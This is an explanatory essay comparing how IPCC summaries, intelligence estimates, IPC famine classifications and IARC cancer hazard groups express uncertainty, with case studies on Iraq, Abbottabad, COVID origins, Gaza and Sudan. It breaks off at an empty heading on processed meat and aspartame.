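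Governments may not stand by a text they have approved. After they approved the 2018 summary on 1.5 °C of warming, the United States had a statement added to the meeting report saying that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. At that year's UN climate conference, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia opposed a decision to "welcome" the report. Nevertheless, De Pryck considers approval one of the main reasons policymakers regard IPCC reports as legitimate. Both sides in a negotiation can cite a sentence that neither rejected in the plenary, even if one of them now wants to disown it.

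### Deletion, softening and clarification

Mach and colleagues compared drafts and final versions of all eight summaries from the Fourth and Fifth Assessments. Each summary grew by 17% to 53% between the draft that governments received for comment and the approved text. Even the Berlin summary grew by 27%, not counting words in figures and tables, but it lost 33 words for every 100 it gained. Working Group II's 2007 summary, which also came out of an unusually tense session, lost 47 words per 100 gained, and the other six lost between 7 and 17.

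Politically sensitive passages often became longer during approval. In Working Group I's 2013 summary, the findings on cumulative carbon dioxide emissions grew from 145 words to 275. According to *Changing climate change*, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil had opposed this material, and delegates reportedly approved it last. The chapter's authors had prepared for objections after seeing review comments and hearing rumours. A passage on the apparent slowdown in warming after 1998, which had attracted press coverage before the session, grew from 54 words to 128. The added text may explain a finding better, or its caveats may make the finding harder to see.

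Word counts can't distinguish deletion from softening or clarification. The 75% figure was deleted in Berlin, which readers can discover by checking the chapters. Replacing "appreciable" with "discernible" softened a finding, because the new sentence claimed less. Softening is harder to notice in a finished text, since the sentence is still there and true. Clarification changes the words, for example by replacing jargon, without changing the strength of the claim. Scientific American's *Spot the Differences in New IPCC Report* recounts that Thomas Stocker, the co-chair of Working Group I, said in 2013 that most changes to that year's summary were clarifications.

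Mach and colleagues examined all 886 revisions to Working Group II's 2014 summary to find out why the text changed, and assigned each revision up to two purposes. Authors made 598 of the revisions before the approval session, in response to governments' written comments, and the other 288 came during it.

| Purpose | Share before the session | Share during the session |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 20% | 13% |
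| Scientific rigour | 18% | 10% |
| Explanation | 12% | 14% |
| Comprehensiveness | 8% | 15% |
| Policy relevance | 6% | 15% |
| Emphasis and balance | 12% | 17% |
| Degree of qualification | 5% | 6% |

Two-thirds of the changes therefore came before the delegates met, and written comments alone could have given governments much of the improvement in clarity and rigour. The session added more examples and policy-relevant material. It also brought more changes of emphasis and balance. Any softening would probably appear among these, but the figures do not show whether they made the findings stronger or weaker.

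The researchers had inside knowledge of this summary, and one of them, Field, had co-chaired the Working Group that produced it. They were well placed to know why a phrase had changed, but they also had a reason to view the process favourably. The session was not among those with the heaviest deletions, so the results are a better guide to an ordinary approval than to one like Berlin.

No study appears to have measured whether approval raises or lowers stated confidence. Mach and colleagues' closest category, "degree of qualification", has about 90 entries, but they do not say in which direction the changes went. Delegates have pushed in both directions. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait wanted weaker language in Madrid, while the German delegate who queried "virtually certain" in 2021 had a stronger statement in mind.

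Governments also influence the summaries indirectly when authors leave out low-confidence findings because they expect objections. A researcher could measure the direct effect by matching each finding in the draft to its approved version and comparing the terms. The IPCC's rules require it to publish the review drafts, the comments and the authors' responses, so the material is available.

### Dates and money in the Seventh Assessment

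Governments met in Interlaken, Switzerland, in March 2023 to approve the Synthesis Report, the last report of the Sixth Assessment. More than 650 people attended from 135 countries and 121 observer organisations, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*. Governments had already approved summaries of the reports that the Synthesis Report drew on, so delegates were negotiating much of the same material a second time.

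Governments also decide an assessment's outline, timetable and budget by consensus. They have failed to agree on a timetable for the Seventh Assessment at six meetings since 2024. Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is 'unprecedented' in IPCC history* (2025) reports that by the October 2025 meeting in Lima even "once-routine" issues had become contentious.

The main dispute is whether all three Working Group reports should come out in time for the second global stocktake, a review of collective progress under the Paris Agreement that ends in late 2028. Small island states are among those that want them in time. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among the most vocal supporters of publishing the reports on impacts and on cutting emissions later, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the October 2026 meeting in Addis Ababa. That meeting narrowed the choice to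 four timetables, which Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, lists:

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Cutting emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The first report would appear 32 or 33 months after the IPCC selected the authors in August 2025, and the last after 37 to 47 months, which would be a long wait for a finding about AI. Supporters of a later date say that the faster options would rush the authors and let a political deadline determine the science. Under all four options, only the physical science report would be ready by the end of the stocktake's technical phase in June 2028, so even the faster options would not fully achieve their purpose.

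The dispute has also held up the budget, because some countries object to spending plans that they think favour a particular timetable. The chair, Jim Skea, suspended the Addis Ababa meeting without settling the timetable or the budget. In November, IPCC authors warned of a funding crunch in an open letter (Berwyn, 2026, *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit*). Governments met again online in early December and agreed on a partial budget for 2027, which Skea called a "severe compromise".

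Governments put off deciding the AR7 timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. Skea had said in April 2026 that all the reports could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments decided before the end of 2026. The IPCC announced that its work could continue, but Robert Vautard, a co-chair of Working Group I, told *Le Figaro* that the announcement was "optimistic", even "misleading", because the work would continue under very difficult conditions. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) quotes his remarks.

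Consensus covers only the governments that take part. Before the December meeting, more than 30 African countries warned the IPCC that unreliable electricity and internet connections would make it hard to join online. A negotiator from Chad said in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the meeting that fewer than ten managed to join. Because the plenary treats silence as consent, a delegate who has lost the connection is counted as consenting.

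In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the IPCC. The rules count every member of the United Nations or the World Meteorological Organization as a member of the IPCC, so it is unclear what withdrawal means beyond not attending and not paying. American scientists can still take part. Universities in the US Academic Alliance for the IPCC have observer status, so they can nominate experts directly. But neither the scientists nor the universities can approve a summary on their government's behalf, so the United States will have less ownership of the next one.

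The IPCC is supposed to review its principles and procedures every five years. In March 2026, governments postponed the review to future sessions, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *IPCC wraps up 64th plenary session in Bangkok* (2026).

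## Probability words in intelligence estimates

In March 1951 the American intelligence agencies had to judge whether the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia, which had broken with Moscow three years earlier. In a National Intelligence Estimate, a report of their joint view for the president and other senior officials, they concluded that an attack that year "should be considered a serious possibility".

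Sherman Kent sat on the Board of National Estimates, which had agreed on the wording. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, he recalls that a few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was surprised, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other Board members what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

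This troubled Kent more than the misunderstanding with the State Department. The estimate was the office's 29th, and for five months the Board might have been agreeing on words without agreeing on what they meant. Even so, *NIE 29/1* (1951), an update that May, repeated the phrase. It reported that the Soviet satellites could now attack with less warning, which gave "added emphasis" to the "serious possibility". Readers could tell that the danger had grown, but not what the probability had been before or what it was now.

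Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Max Foster, tried to standardize the vocabulary. They first assigned odds to 11 phrases, then decided that intelligence was seldom good enough to support 11 grades and that readers would miss the distinctions. Their second attempt started from the numbers and had five grades.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 points |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
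| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

They kept "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and banned adjectives in front of it. Kent also noticed that the table's words for low probabilities, such as "improbable", sound like a reason to stop worrying, even though a 30% chance of something dangerous is important. Experiments by Juanchich and colleagues supported his observation about 60 years later.

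Some of Kent's colleagues laughed at the table. Others, whom he called "poets", objected that it gave ordinary language a bogus precision. He admitted that there were probably as many poets among the readers as among the writers. In a survey from the same period, the 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers who responded largely agreed on what "likely" and "probable" meant, but not on "possible".

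### The American and British scales

Kent gave up hope of an official table, but American analysts now have one. It is part of Intelligence Community Directive 203, published as ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American agencies. British analysts use a "probability yardstick", which the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out. Here are both, beside the nearest IPCC terms:

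| US directive | British yardstick | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain, 95–99% | Almost certain, 95% to below 100% | Virtually certain, 99–100% |
| Very likely, 80–95% | Highly likely, 80–90% | Very likely, 90–100% |
| Likely, 55–80% | Likely, 55–75% | Likely, 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance, 45–55% | Realistic possibility, 40% to below 50% | About as likely as not, 33–66% |
| Unlikely, 20–45% | Unlikely, 25–35% | Unlikely, 0–33% |
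| Very unlikely, 5–20% | Highly unlikely, 10–20% | Very unlikely, 0–10% |
| Almost no chance, 1–5% | Remote chance, above 0% to 5% | Exceptionally unlikely, 0–1% |

American intelligence analysts call an outcome with an 85% probability "very likely", while the IPCC calls it "likely". American and British analysts both call an outcome with a 60% probability "likely", but the IPCC would call it "more likely than not". Both intelligence scales also put an upper limit on "likely", which the IPCC's scale does not.

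The British ranges have gaps of about five points between them, so a change of word means that the estimate has moved by at least about five points. On the American scale, an analyst who moves from 79% to 81% has to change the word, and a reader may think that something important has happened. But the British gaps force an analyst who estimates 77% to round up or down, and they leave one who estimates exactly 50% with no term. "Realistic possibility" also breaks Kent's rule against adjectives, though it has a definition.

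American and British analysts both rate confidence separately from probability. The American directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, which IPCC authors do routinely. British analysts rate their confidence high, moderate or low after considering their information, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They also state what remains uncertain and, where appropriate, what would raise their confidence.

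Dhami (2018) found that intelligence analysts used a wide variety of phrases to express uncertainty. These phrases did not include some terms from the official scale, and analysts may use other terms on the scale differently from their official definitions.

### "High confidence" in Iraq's weapons

The American rules grew partly out of a failure, the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) quotes two of its findings, one beginning "we assess" and the other "we judge", that Iraq had resumed making mustard gas and sarin and that all the main parts of its biological weapons programme were active. The estimate also listed confidence levels for selected judgements, including "high confidence" that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons. After the 2003 invasion,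 searchers found no stockpiles and no active production.

A president might be willing to go to war over such weapons only if they were at least 90% likely to exist. "We assess" implies that the analysts think a claim is more likely true than false, so the probability could be 55% or 98%. Adding "high confidence" does not show whether it reaches 90%, because the estimate did not explain the term, according to a research paper by the National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence staff. The president could take the term to mean a probability well above 90%, good sources, or merely that none of the agencies disagreed.

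A numerical probability would have been clearer, but it would not have corrected the analysis. The political scientist Robert Jervis has argued that analysts went wrong because they found it so plausible that Saddam Hussein would pursue such weapons. An assumption like that can support many findings, which all fail if it is wrong. But if the analysts had written "90%", the president would at least have had a reason to plan for the 10% chance that there were no weapons to find.

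Intelligence analysts have long made plain assertions in their estimates. *Verbal probability expressions in national intelligence estimates* (Kesselman, 2008) examined 50 words in the key judgements of estimates from the 1950s onwards and found that analysts used "will" most often, over 700 times. In 2004 Congress required evaluators to check whether intelligence reports properly expressed uncertainty, and the first version of Directive 203 followed in 2007. The directive has not fully changed the habit. The 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the American presidential election printed a seven-step scale of probability terms, but as Friedman and colleagues point out, its key judgements used none of them and gave only levels of confidence.

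### Five opinions about one house

In the spring of 2011 President Obama had to decide whether to raid a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden might be living. This time the president heard numbers. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, draw on published accounts of the discussions:

- The leader of the CIA team put the probability as high as 95%.
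- Most people were at about 80%.
- Michael Morell, a senior CIA official who had taken part in the debate over Iraq's weapons, said 60%.
- A "Red Team", with instructions to question the evidence, came out at 30 or 40%.

Obama complained that this gave him "not more certainty but more confusion", and concluded that the odds were about 50/50.

Friedman and Zeckhauser think the president should have averaged the estimates. If 40% of the marbles in one urn are red and 80% in another, someone who picks an urn at random and draws a marble has a 60% chance of getting red. In the same way, a president who finds two estimates equally credible should act on the figure halfway between them. The average of 40, 60, 80 and 95% is 69%. The Red Team's instructions biased its figure downwards, so it deserves less weight, and leaving it out raises the average to 78%. Also leaving out the team leader's figure,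 because he may have been too attached to his own evidence, lowers the average to 70%. It is hard to get 50% with any reasonable weighting.

Averaging analysts' probabilities can be badly misleading if they have seen different evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe two analysts who both start with a 5% probability that one country will attack another. One learns of secret arms imports and goes up to 30%. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and goes up to 40%. The average is 35%, but somebody who knew both facts should give a higher probability than either analyst. If the two facts are independent pieces of evidence, Bayes' rule gives about 84%. Obama's advisers had mostly seen the same material, and Morell told him that their differences came from past experience.

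The spread of figures also failed to show how much the advisers might learn by waiting. Friedman and Zeckhauser propose that analysts report this as an estimate's "responsiveness". In their three examples, the probability today is always 70%:

| What analysts expect to learn | Possible estimates in a month |
|---|---|
| Very little | 60%, 70% or 80%, all equally likely |
| Something useful | 80% (a 75% chance), 50% (20%) or 0% (5%) |
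| Perhaps the answer | 100% (a 35% chance), 70% (50%) or 0% (15%) |

The possible estimates in each row must average 70%, because an analyst who expects to estimate 80% next month should estimate 80% now. But the rows have different implications for the raid. If analysts have exhausted their sources, waiting gains little and gives bin Laden time to notice the surveillance. If they have an even chance of settling the question within a month, the delay may be worth that risk. A president who heard only "low confidence" would not know which of these situations he was in.

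Obama approved the raid believing there was an even chance that bin Laden was there, so he was willing to act at 50% and would have made the same decision at the better figure of 69%. A president who required at least 60% would have called off the raid at 50% and ordered it at 69%. Bin Laden was there, but a single outcome is weak evidence about whose figure was best.

Friedman and Zeckhauser would have given the president one probability and one judgement of responsiveness. This is a good rule for the headline figure, but an average leaves out people's reasons. The compound could have belonged to a drug dealer or some other terrorist, and a president who heard only "69%" would not have known to ask the sceptics about those possibilities.

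### What the CIA said about COVID-19

On 25 January 2025 the CIA released a new judgement, made "with low confidence", that a research-related origin of the COVID-19 pandemic was "more likely than a natural origin". It added that both remained plausible. CBS News' *CIA now says COVID most likely originated from a lab leak* has the full statement.

When only two explanations are compared, "more likely" means any probability above 50%, whether 51% or 90%. "Low confidence" suggests that the evidence was deficient, inconclusive or contradictory (Fortune, 2025). The sentence gave both a confidence level and a likelihood. Directive 203 forbids combining the two in one sentence in analytic reports, but a spokesperson's statement may not count as an analytic report.

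CBS News mentioned the CIA's low confidence in its headline but changed "more likely" to "most likely", which readers could easily take to mean "very probably". KSL's *CIA now says COVID-19 'more likely' to have come from lab* and Fox 5 DC's *CIA says lab leak favored as likely COVID origin* (2025) mentioned the low confidence only below the headline. The *Daily Mail* ran a headline telling readers that Covid "DID come from Chinese lab", which Science Feedback's *Did the CIA conclude that SARS-CoV-2 came from a Chinese lab?* rated misleading. The White House's official web page *Lab Leak* (2025) is subtitled "The True Origins of Covid-19".

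The confidence level was the easiest part to leave out, because the sentence still makes sense without it. Without it, a writer had to exaggerate "more likely" only slightly to report the claim as fact. The CIA might have done better to begin with the weakness of the evidence, which would have made it harder for headline writers to omit.

The CIA had no new intelligence. It had declined for years to choose between the explanations, until its director, William Burns, asked the analysts for a clear determination. Kent described similar pressure when he wrote that, by convention, an analyst could not call something impossible to estimate, because officials would ask what he was paid for. Directive 203 likewise tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong. This advice is reasonable when officials have to act, but it produces findings that are barely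 better than a guess, and the public reads them too.

### How much accuracy words lose

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30%. In writing, they told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he thought they meant the odds were good. Friedman and colleagues open their study with this story, but they measure a different problem, the information lost when analysts use words instead of numbers. An analyst who writes "likely" for both 58% and 78% hides the difference between them, even from readers who know the scale.

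The study used 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 volunteers on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a given date. The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The researchers replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category, then used the Brier score to measure how much worse the forecasts became. The score is the square of the gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not.

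These are the average increases in error:

| Forecasters | Seven terms of Directive 203 | Three confidence levels | Two categories ("we assess" or not) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.7% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained individuals | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained groups | 0.8% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Superforecasters were the top 2% of performers each year. Their losses look very large partly because their original errors were so small. If a superforecaster gives a 98% probability to an event that then happens, the score is 0.0004. With three categories, the forecast becomes 83% and the score 0.028, about 70 times as high, although both forecasts were on the correct side of 50%. The superforecasters' median losses were much smaller, at 1.7%, 54.7% and 141.7%.

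The study gives strong reason not to rely on "we assess" or on confidence levels to convey probability, but little reason to reject the directive's seven terms, which reduced most forecasters' accuracy by less than 1%. The loss must be larger in practice, because the calculation assumes that readers take each term at its midpoint, and the experiments with lay readers show that they don't. The forecasts also concerned events only 76 days ahead on average. None concerned a hidden fact about the present, such as whether Iraq had weapons, though Friedman and colleagues expect analysts to find it easier to make fine probability distinctions about such facts than about future events.

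The usual objection to numbers is that they suggest false precision. The British government gives this as its reason for using words, since most intelligence judgements do not come from quantitative data. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance except greater conviction. Over hundreds of forecasts, events given a 7-in-10 chance should happen more often than those given a 6-in-10 chance, and this can be checked. Forecasters who had an hour's training in probability, or who worked in teams, could make finer distinctions than the rest. Education and skill with numbers made little difference, so the analysts Kent called poets could probably learn to make these distinctions too.

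Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested the objection on national security professionals. Those who received numbers were less willing to support risky actions than those who received words, and more open to gathering further information, so the numbers did not make them reckless. But when the professionals estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident. False precision therefore seems to be more of a danger among the analysts who produce the figures, whom an agency can train, than among the people who read them.

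### Agency heads and printed dissents

In 1951 the Office of National Estimates drafted each estimate from the agencies' written contributions, and about 20 experts worked on the text. The Board then passed it to the Intelligence Advisory Committee, chaired by the Director of Central Intelligence, where the agencies' chiefs gave it "final review, revision, and approval". The procedure is similar today. The National Intelligence Council oversees the drafting, and agency representatives review the text line by line. The agency heads then approve it at a board chaired by the Director of National Intelligence.

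This resembles an IPCC approval session, except that IPCC delegates represent governments that may have to cut emissions because of a finding, whereas agency heads answer for the analysis itself. The president who will use the estimate has no vote on it. The agency heads can still damage the wording. Kent asked who would tell a director that the revision he had just written on a piece of yellow paper broke the vocabulary rules.

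An agency that disagrees with an estimate can state its view in the text under its own name instead of blocking the estimate or giving in. In 2002 most agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau found the evidence inadequate, and the estimate printed its alternative view, which turned out to be right. But the bureau did not dissent from the finding that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, so readers got no such warning on that point.

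A dissent can also be very short. The 2017 assessment concluded that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win the election. It stated that the CIA and the FBI had high confidence in this judgement and the National Security Agency had moderate confidence.

Printed dissents remove one of the main reasons for vague wording. In 1951, Board members who had odds of 20% and 80% in mind could sign the same sentence only because "serious possibility" covered both. If the agencies had been using the present scale and had known they disagreed, some could have written "likely" and others "unlikely", and the State Department would have learned that the experts were divided. Directive 203 now requires analysts to tell readers about significant differences between agencies. At the IPCC, an objection is more likely to lead to a softer sentence than to a printed dissent.

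Five agencies favoured a natural origin for COVID-19, according to Science Feedback, while the FBI and the Energy Department favoured a laboratory origin. Someone who heard only that the CIA favoured a laboratory origin would not have known that most of the agencies with a view favoured a natural one.

Whoever controls publication also has influence. The CIA finished its assessment under Burns, and his successor, John Ratcliffe, ordered its release two days after he was sworn in. Ratcliffe had said in 2023 that a laboratory leak was the only theory supported by science, intelligence and common sense. IANS's *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified documents alleging Fauci influenced Covid origin assessments* (2026) reported that Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, released documents in June 2026 which she said showed that Anthony Fauci, formerly the government's leading infectious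 disease official, had influenced the agencies' assessments.

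## Findings issued as categories: famine and cancer hazard

Intelligence analysts can move from "likely" to "very likely" as their evidence improves. The international bodies that assess famine and the causes of cancer instead put each case into one of a few named classes, and governments, companies and newspapers react to the name.

The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) is a partnership of UN agencies, charities and regional organisations, and is separate from the climate panel (IPCC). Its analysts place areas in one of five phases, from minimal food insecurity to famine.

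### Three thresholds for famine

Under the IPC's *Technical Manual Version 3.1* (2021), an area is in famine when it has reached three thresholds:

- at least 20% of households have an extreme lack of food
- at least 30% of children under five are acutely malnourished
- at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation, or from malnutrition combined with disease.

The threshold for deaths is very high. A camp of 400,000 people would reach it only if 80 people died each day, and a place that stayed at the threshold for a year would lose about 7% of its population. Analysts do not count deaths from violence, even in a war.

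Hunger usually comes first, then malnutrition, then deaths, so an area that has reached all three thresholds has been short of food for some time. The manual acknowledges that any response to a famine finding comes late, because many people will already have died. It therefore calls for urgent action earlier, in Phase 4 ("Emergency").

### Solid and reasonable evidence

The IPC grades the evidence for a famine separately from its severity. According to an IPC fact sheet (2024), "famine with solid evidence" requires clear and compelling evidence on all three thresholds. "Famine with reasonable evidence" requires clear evidence that an area has reached two of them, and analysts must reasonably judge from everything else they know that it has probably reached the third.

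Until 2022 the IPC called the lower grade "Famine Likely", a label it had introduced in 2019 for places where analysts could not collect enough data for a full classification. The severity was supposed to be the same under both grades, and only the confidence differed.

The new name makes the finding sound much firmer. "Famine Likely" left doubt about whether there was a famine, and the manual's standard message for it was that limited evidence did not allow confirmation. "Famine with reasonable evidence" opens with the word "famine", and a journalist can easily drop the other three. Neither label gives a probability. The thresholds for hunger, malnutrition and deaths are public, but readers don't know whether analysts must be 60% or 90% sure that deaths in an area have reached the threshold.

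Even the IPC's partners have counted famines differently since the change. In 2020 the IPC applied the old label to part of Pibor county in South Sudan, and its fact sheet now lists Pibor among four famines confirmed in 15 years. But the UN's World Food Programme (WFP 2024) called the 2024 finding in Sudan only the third ever, a count that excludes Pibor.

### The Famine Review Committee

Independent experts on the Famine Review Committee must review any proposed famine classification before the IPC's partners announce it. The committee has four to six members, according to *The Famine Review Process and Famine Review Committee (FRC)* (2024) by FEWS NET, a famine-warning network that the US government founded in 1985.

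A review starts when a country's analysts conclude that an area is in famine, or cannot agree whether it is. The IPC's central office or one of its partners can also request one. First, staff who, as far as possible, took no part in the analysis check the evidence and list the problems. The committee then receives the analysts' worksheets and raw data, and can question the analysts. It considers how recent and reliable each source is, and whether the sources agree. It collects no data of its own, and usually concludes that a classification is or is not "plausible".

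The national government is told the result but has no vote on it. A review typically takes two to three weeks, far less than the IPCC takes to review and approve a summary. The IPC says it only classifies, and leaves any formal declaration of famine to governments and international agencies, a distinction newspapers rarely make.

### Gaza, August 2025

In March 2024, the IPC first warned that famine in Gaza was "imminent", according to CSIS's *Tracking Gaza's Descent into Famine*. More aid arrived that summer, and in its first four reviews the committee did not find that famine was under way. For the fifth review, analysts met from 30 July to 4 August 2025. They could not reach a conclusion about deaths in Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City, and passed the question to the committee.

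The IPC Famine Review Committee's *Conclusions and Recommendations* (2025) came out on 22 August and classified the governorate as in famine with reasonable evidence. The evidence on the three thresholds was of very different quality:

| Threshold | Evidence for Gaza Governorate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger | 36% of households in a telephone survey reported very severe hunger | The list of numbers covered 80% of the Strip's households |
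| Malnutrition | Arm measurements showed more than 15% of children malnourished, with the rate doubling about every four weeks | The children were not a random sample |
| Deaths | No direct measurement of deaths from malnutrition | No survey adequately covered the previous six weeks |

The hunger result, 36%, was clearly above the 20% threshold. The survey reached 504 households in the governorate, so chance alone would move that figure by only about four percentage points either way.

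For malnutrition, the IPC prefers to compare children's weight with their height, and the 30% threshold applies to that measure. Nobody had such data for Gaza, where health workers had instead measured the circumference of children's upper arms. Arm measurement usually identifies fewer children as malnourished. In nine surveys from the Middle East, the median rate by weight and height was 1.9 times the median rate by arm measurement. A rate of 15% by arm therefore corresponds to about 28.5% by weight and height, close to the 30% threshold. A result above 15% by arm can mean either Phase 4 or Phase 5, so analysts also have to consider food supplies, disease and other evidence.

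The evidence on deaths was the weakest part of the case. By 15 August, Gaza's health ministry had attributed 240 deaths to malnutrition or starvation since early 2024, and the recent rate was six a day. For the whole Strip, with 2.1 million people, the famine threshold would be 420 deaths a day. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the committee applied the threshold only to Gaza Governorate and the ministry missed many deaths. A malnourished child who died of diarrhoea at home would count towards the threshold but probably not appear in the ministry's figures. The committee inferred from disease, the collapse of health care and the rapid rise in malnutrition that the governorate had crossed the threshold. The inference is plausible, but nobody could check it against a measured death rate.

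Israel's foreign ministry rejected the finding the same day, saying that there was no famine and that the IPC had relied on "Hamas lies", according to L'Orient Today's *Israel rejects IPC report, says 'no famine in Gaza'* (2025). In a longer reply in September, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) accused the committee of departing from the IPC's own guidelines on the most important indicators.

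In December, the IPC Famine Review Committee's *Additional Considerations from the Famine Review Committee Relating to Gaza Analyses* (2025) defended the 15% cut-off against the committee's critics. The committee had used this cut-off in every review of Gaza since arm measurements became available in March 2024, and in four of the five reviews it had not led to the highest class for malnutrition. The cut-off was also in the IPC's manual two years before the war, as an option for what was then "Famine Likely". These are good answers to the charge that the committee changed the rules to get a famine.

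The sample of children is harder to judge. Parents may be more likely to bring in a child who looks ill, which would raise the measured rate. But many of the children were receiving extra food, and the screening often excluded those already in treatment, both of which would lower it. The committee judged that the data probably understated malnutrition. A random survey could have settled the matter. Aid organisations had planned one during the ceasefire of early 2025, but fighting resumed before it took place.

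The committee found conditions in North Gaza similar to or worse than those in Gaza Governorate, but recommended leaving North Gaza unclassified because there was too little evidence. Someone who looked only for areas in famine could have thought North Gaza was better off than Gaza Governorate.

The committee also projected that famine would spread to two more governorates, Deir al-Balah and Khan Younis, by the end of September. More supplies had started to enter Gaza in early August, a ceasefire began in October, and in December the IPC no longer classified any part of the Strip as in famine. The committee argues that a projection is effective, not inaccurate, if it leads to action that prevents a famine. That is sensible for an early-warning system, but it makes calibration almost impossible to check, since the projection can count as a success whether or not famine follows. Readers can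 at least compare events with the committee's published assumptions, such as continued fighting and only a modest improvement in aid.

### Sudan, 2024 and 2025

Governments have no vote on the committee, but they usually lead the national group whose analysis it reviews. Sudan's army-backed government used its lead role to delay and weaken findings during the war between the army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF), which began in April 2023.

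Data from January 2024 already put malnutrition above the famine threshold in Zamzam, a camp for displaced people in North Darfur, according to ABC News' *Famine conditions in Sudan's North Darfur are likely to continue through October*. The committee did not confirm the famine until 1 August. Reuters found that government obstruction had delayed the finding by months (McNeill, Eltahir and colleagues, 2024, *Global hunger monitor says famine in war-torn Sudan is spreading*). The committee concluded that Zamzam had passed the thresholds for malnutrition and deaths, so the evidence there was weakest for hunger, whereas in Gaza it was weakest for deaths.

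That October, the government temporarily stopped the national group's work. When the group resumed, it left out important malnutrition data, according to the committee, and did not acknowledge famine. The committee reviewed the evidence anyway. On 24 December it reported famine in five areas, including Zamzam, and projected famine in five more by May 2025. Parts of Khartoum and Gezira might also have been in famine, but there was not enough data to confirm it.

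The government suspended its participation in the IPC the day before the report came out. *Sudan drops out of hunger-monitor system on eve of famine report* (Abdelaziz, McNeill and colleagues, 2024) describes a letter in which the agriculture minister complained that the report lacked recent malnutrition data. The omissions by the government's own group undercut this complaint. His doubt that the IPC could collect data in territory the RSF controlled was fairer, but a lack of data from a war zone is not evidence that people there have enough to eat.

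Aid workers and diplomats told McNeill and colleagues that the government slowed the aid response after the Zamzam finding, even though a famine finding is supposed to bring help. Visa approvals for foreign aid workers fell sharply. In the areas the IPC reviewed that December, only 10% of people had received food aid in the previous three months. The government blamed the RSF for problems delivering aid.

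In November 2025 the IPC reported famine in two more Sudanese cities, El Fasher and Kadugli, again with reasonable evidence. NPR's *A declaration of famine is rare* (2025) notes that this was the second famine finding of the year, after Gaza. The committee had expected famine in El Fasher by May. The RSF captured the city after a long siege, about a week before the announcement, so the finding came too late for many of the people it described. The IPC thought conditions in a third city, Dilling, were probably similar to those in Kadugli, but it had too little data to classify Dilling.

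### Groups of cancer hazards

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization (WHO), classifies substances, occupations and habits by how strong the evidence is that they can cause cancer. Working groups of invited scientists consider studies of people, studies of animals and evidence on mechanisms, such as damage to DNA.

| Group | Label | Usual basis | Examples |
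|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic to humans | Sufficient evidence from studies of people | Tobacco smoke, asbestos, processed meat |
| 2A | Probably carcinogenic | Two of: limited evidence in people, sufficient evidence in animals, strong evidence on mechanisms | Red meat, the weedkiller glyphosate |
| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic | One of these | Aspartame, radio waves from mobile phones |
| 3 | Not classifiable | Too little evidence for the other groups | Coffee |

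The agency assesses hazard, meaning whether something can cause cancer under some circumstances. Its groups do not describe risk, which is the chance that exposure at the amounts people encounter will cause cancer. A substance that doubles someone's chance of cancer and one that raises it by 1% could both be in Group 1 if the evidence for each were good enough.

Under the agency's rules, the words "probably" and "possibly" in these labels also have no numerical meaning and indicate only stronger and weaker evidence. A reader who knows the IPCC's scale might take "probably carcinogenic" to mean a probability of at least 66%, which the agency has never claimed.

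A substance in Group 3 is not necessarily safe. The agency once had a Group 4, "probably not carcinogenic", but in nearly 50 years it put only one chemical there, caprolactam, which is used to make nylon. It abolished the group in 2019.

### Processed meat and aspartame

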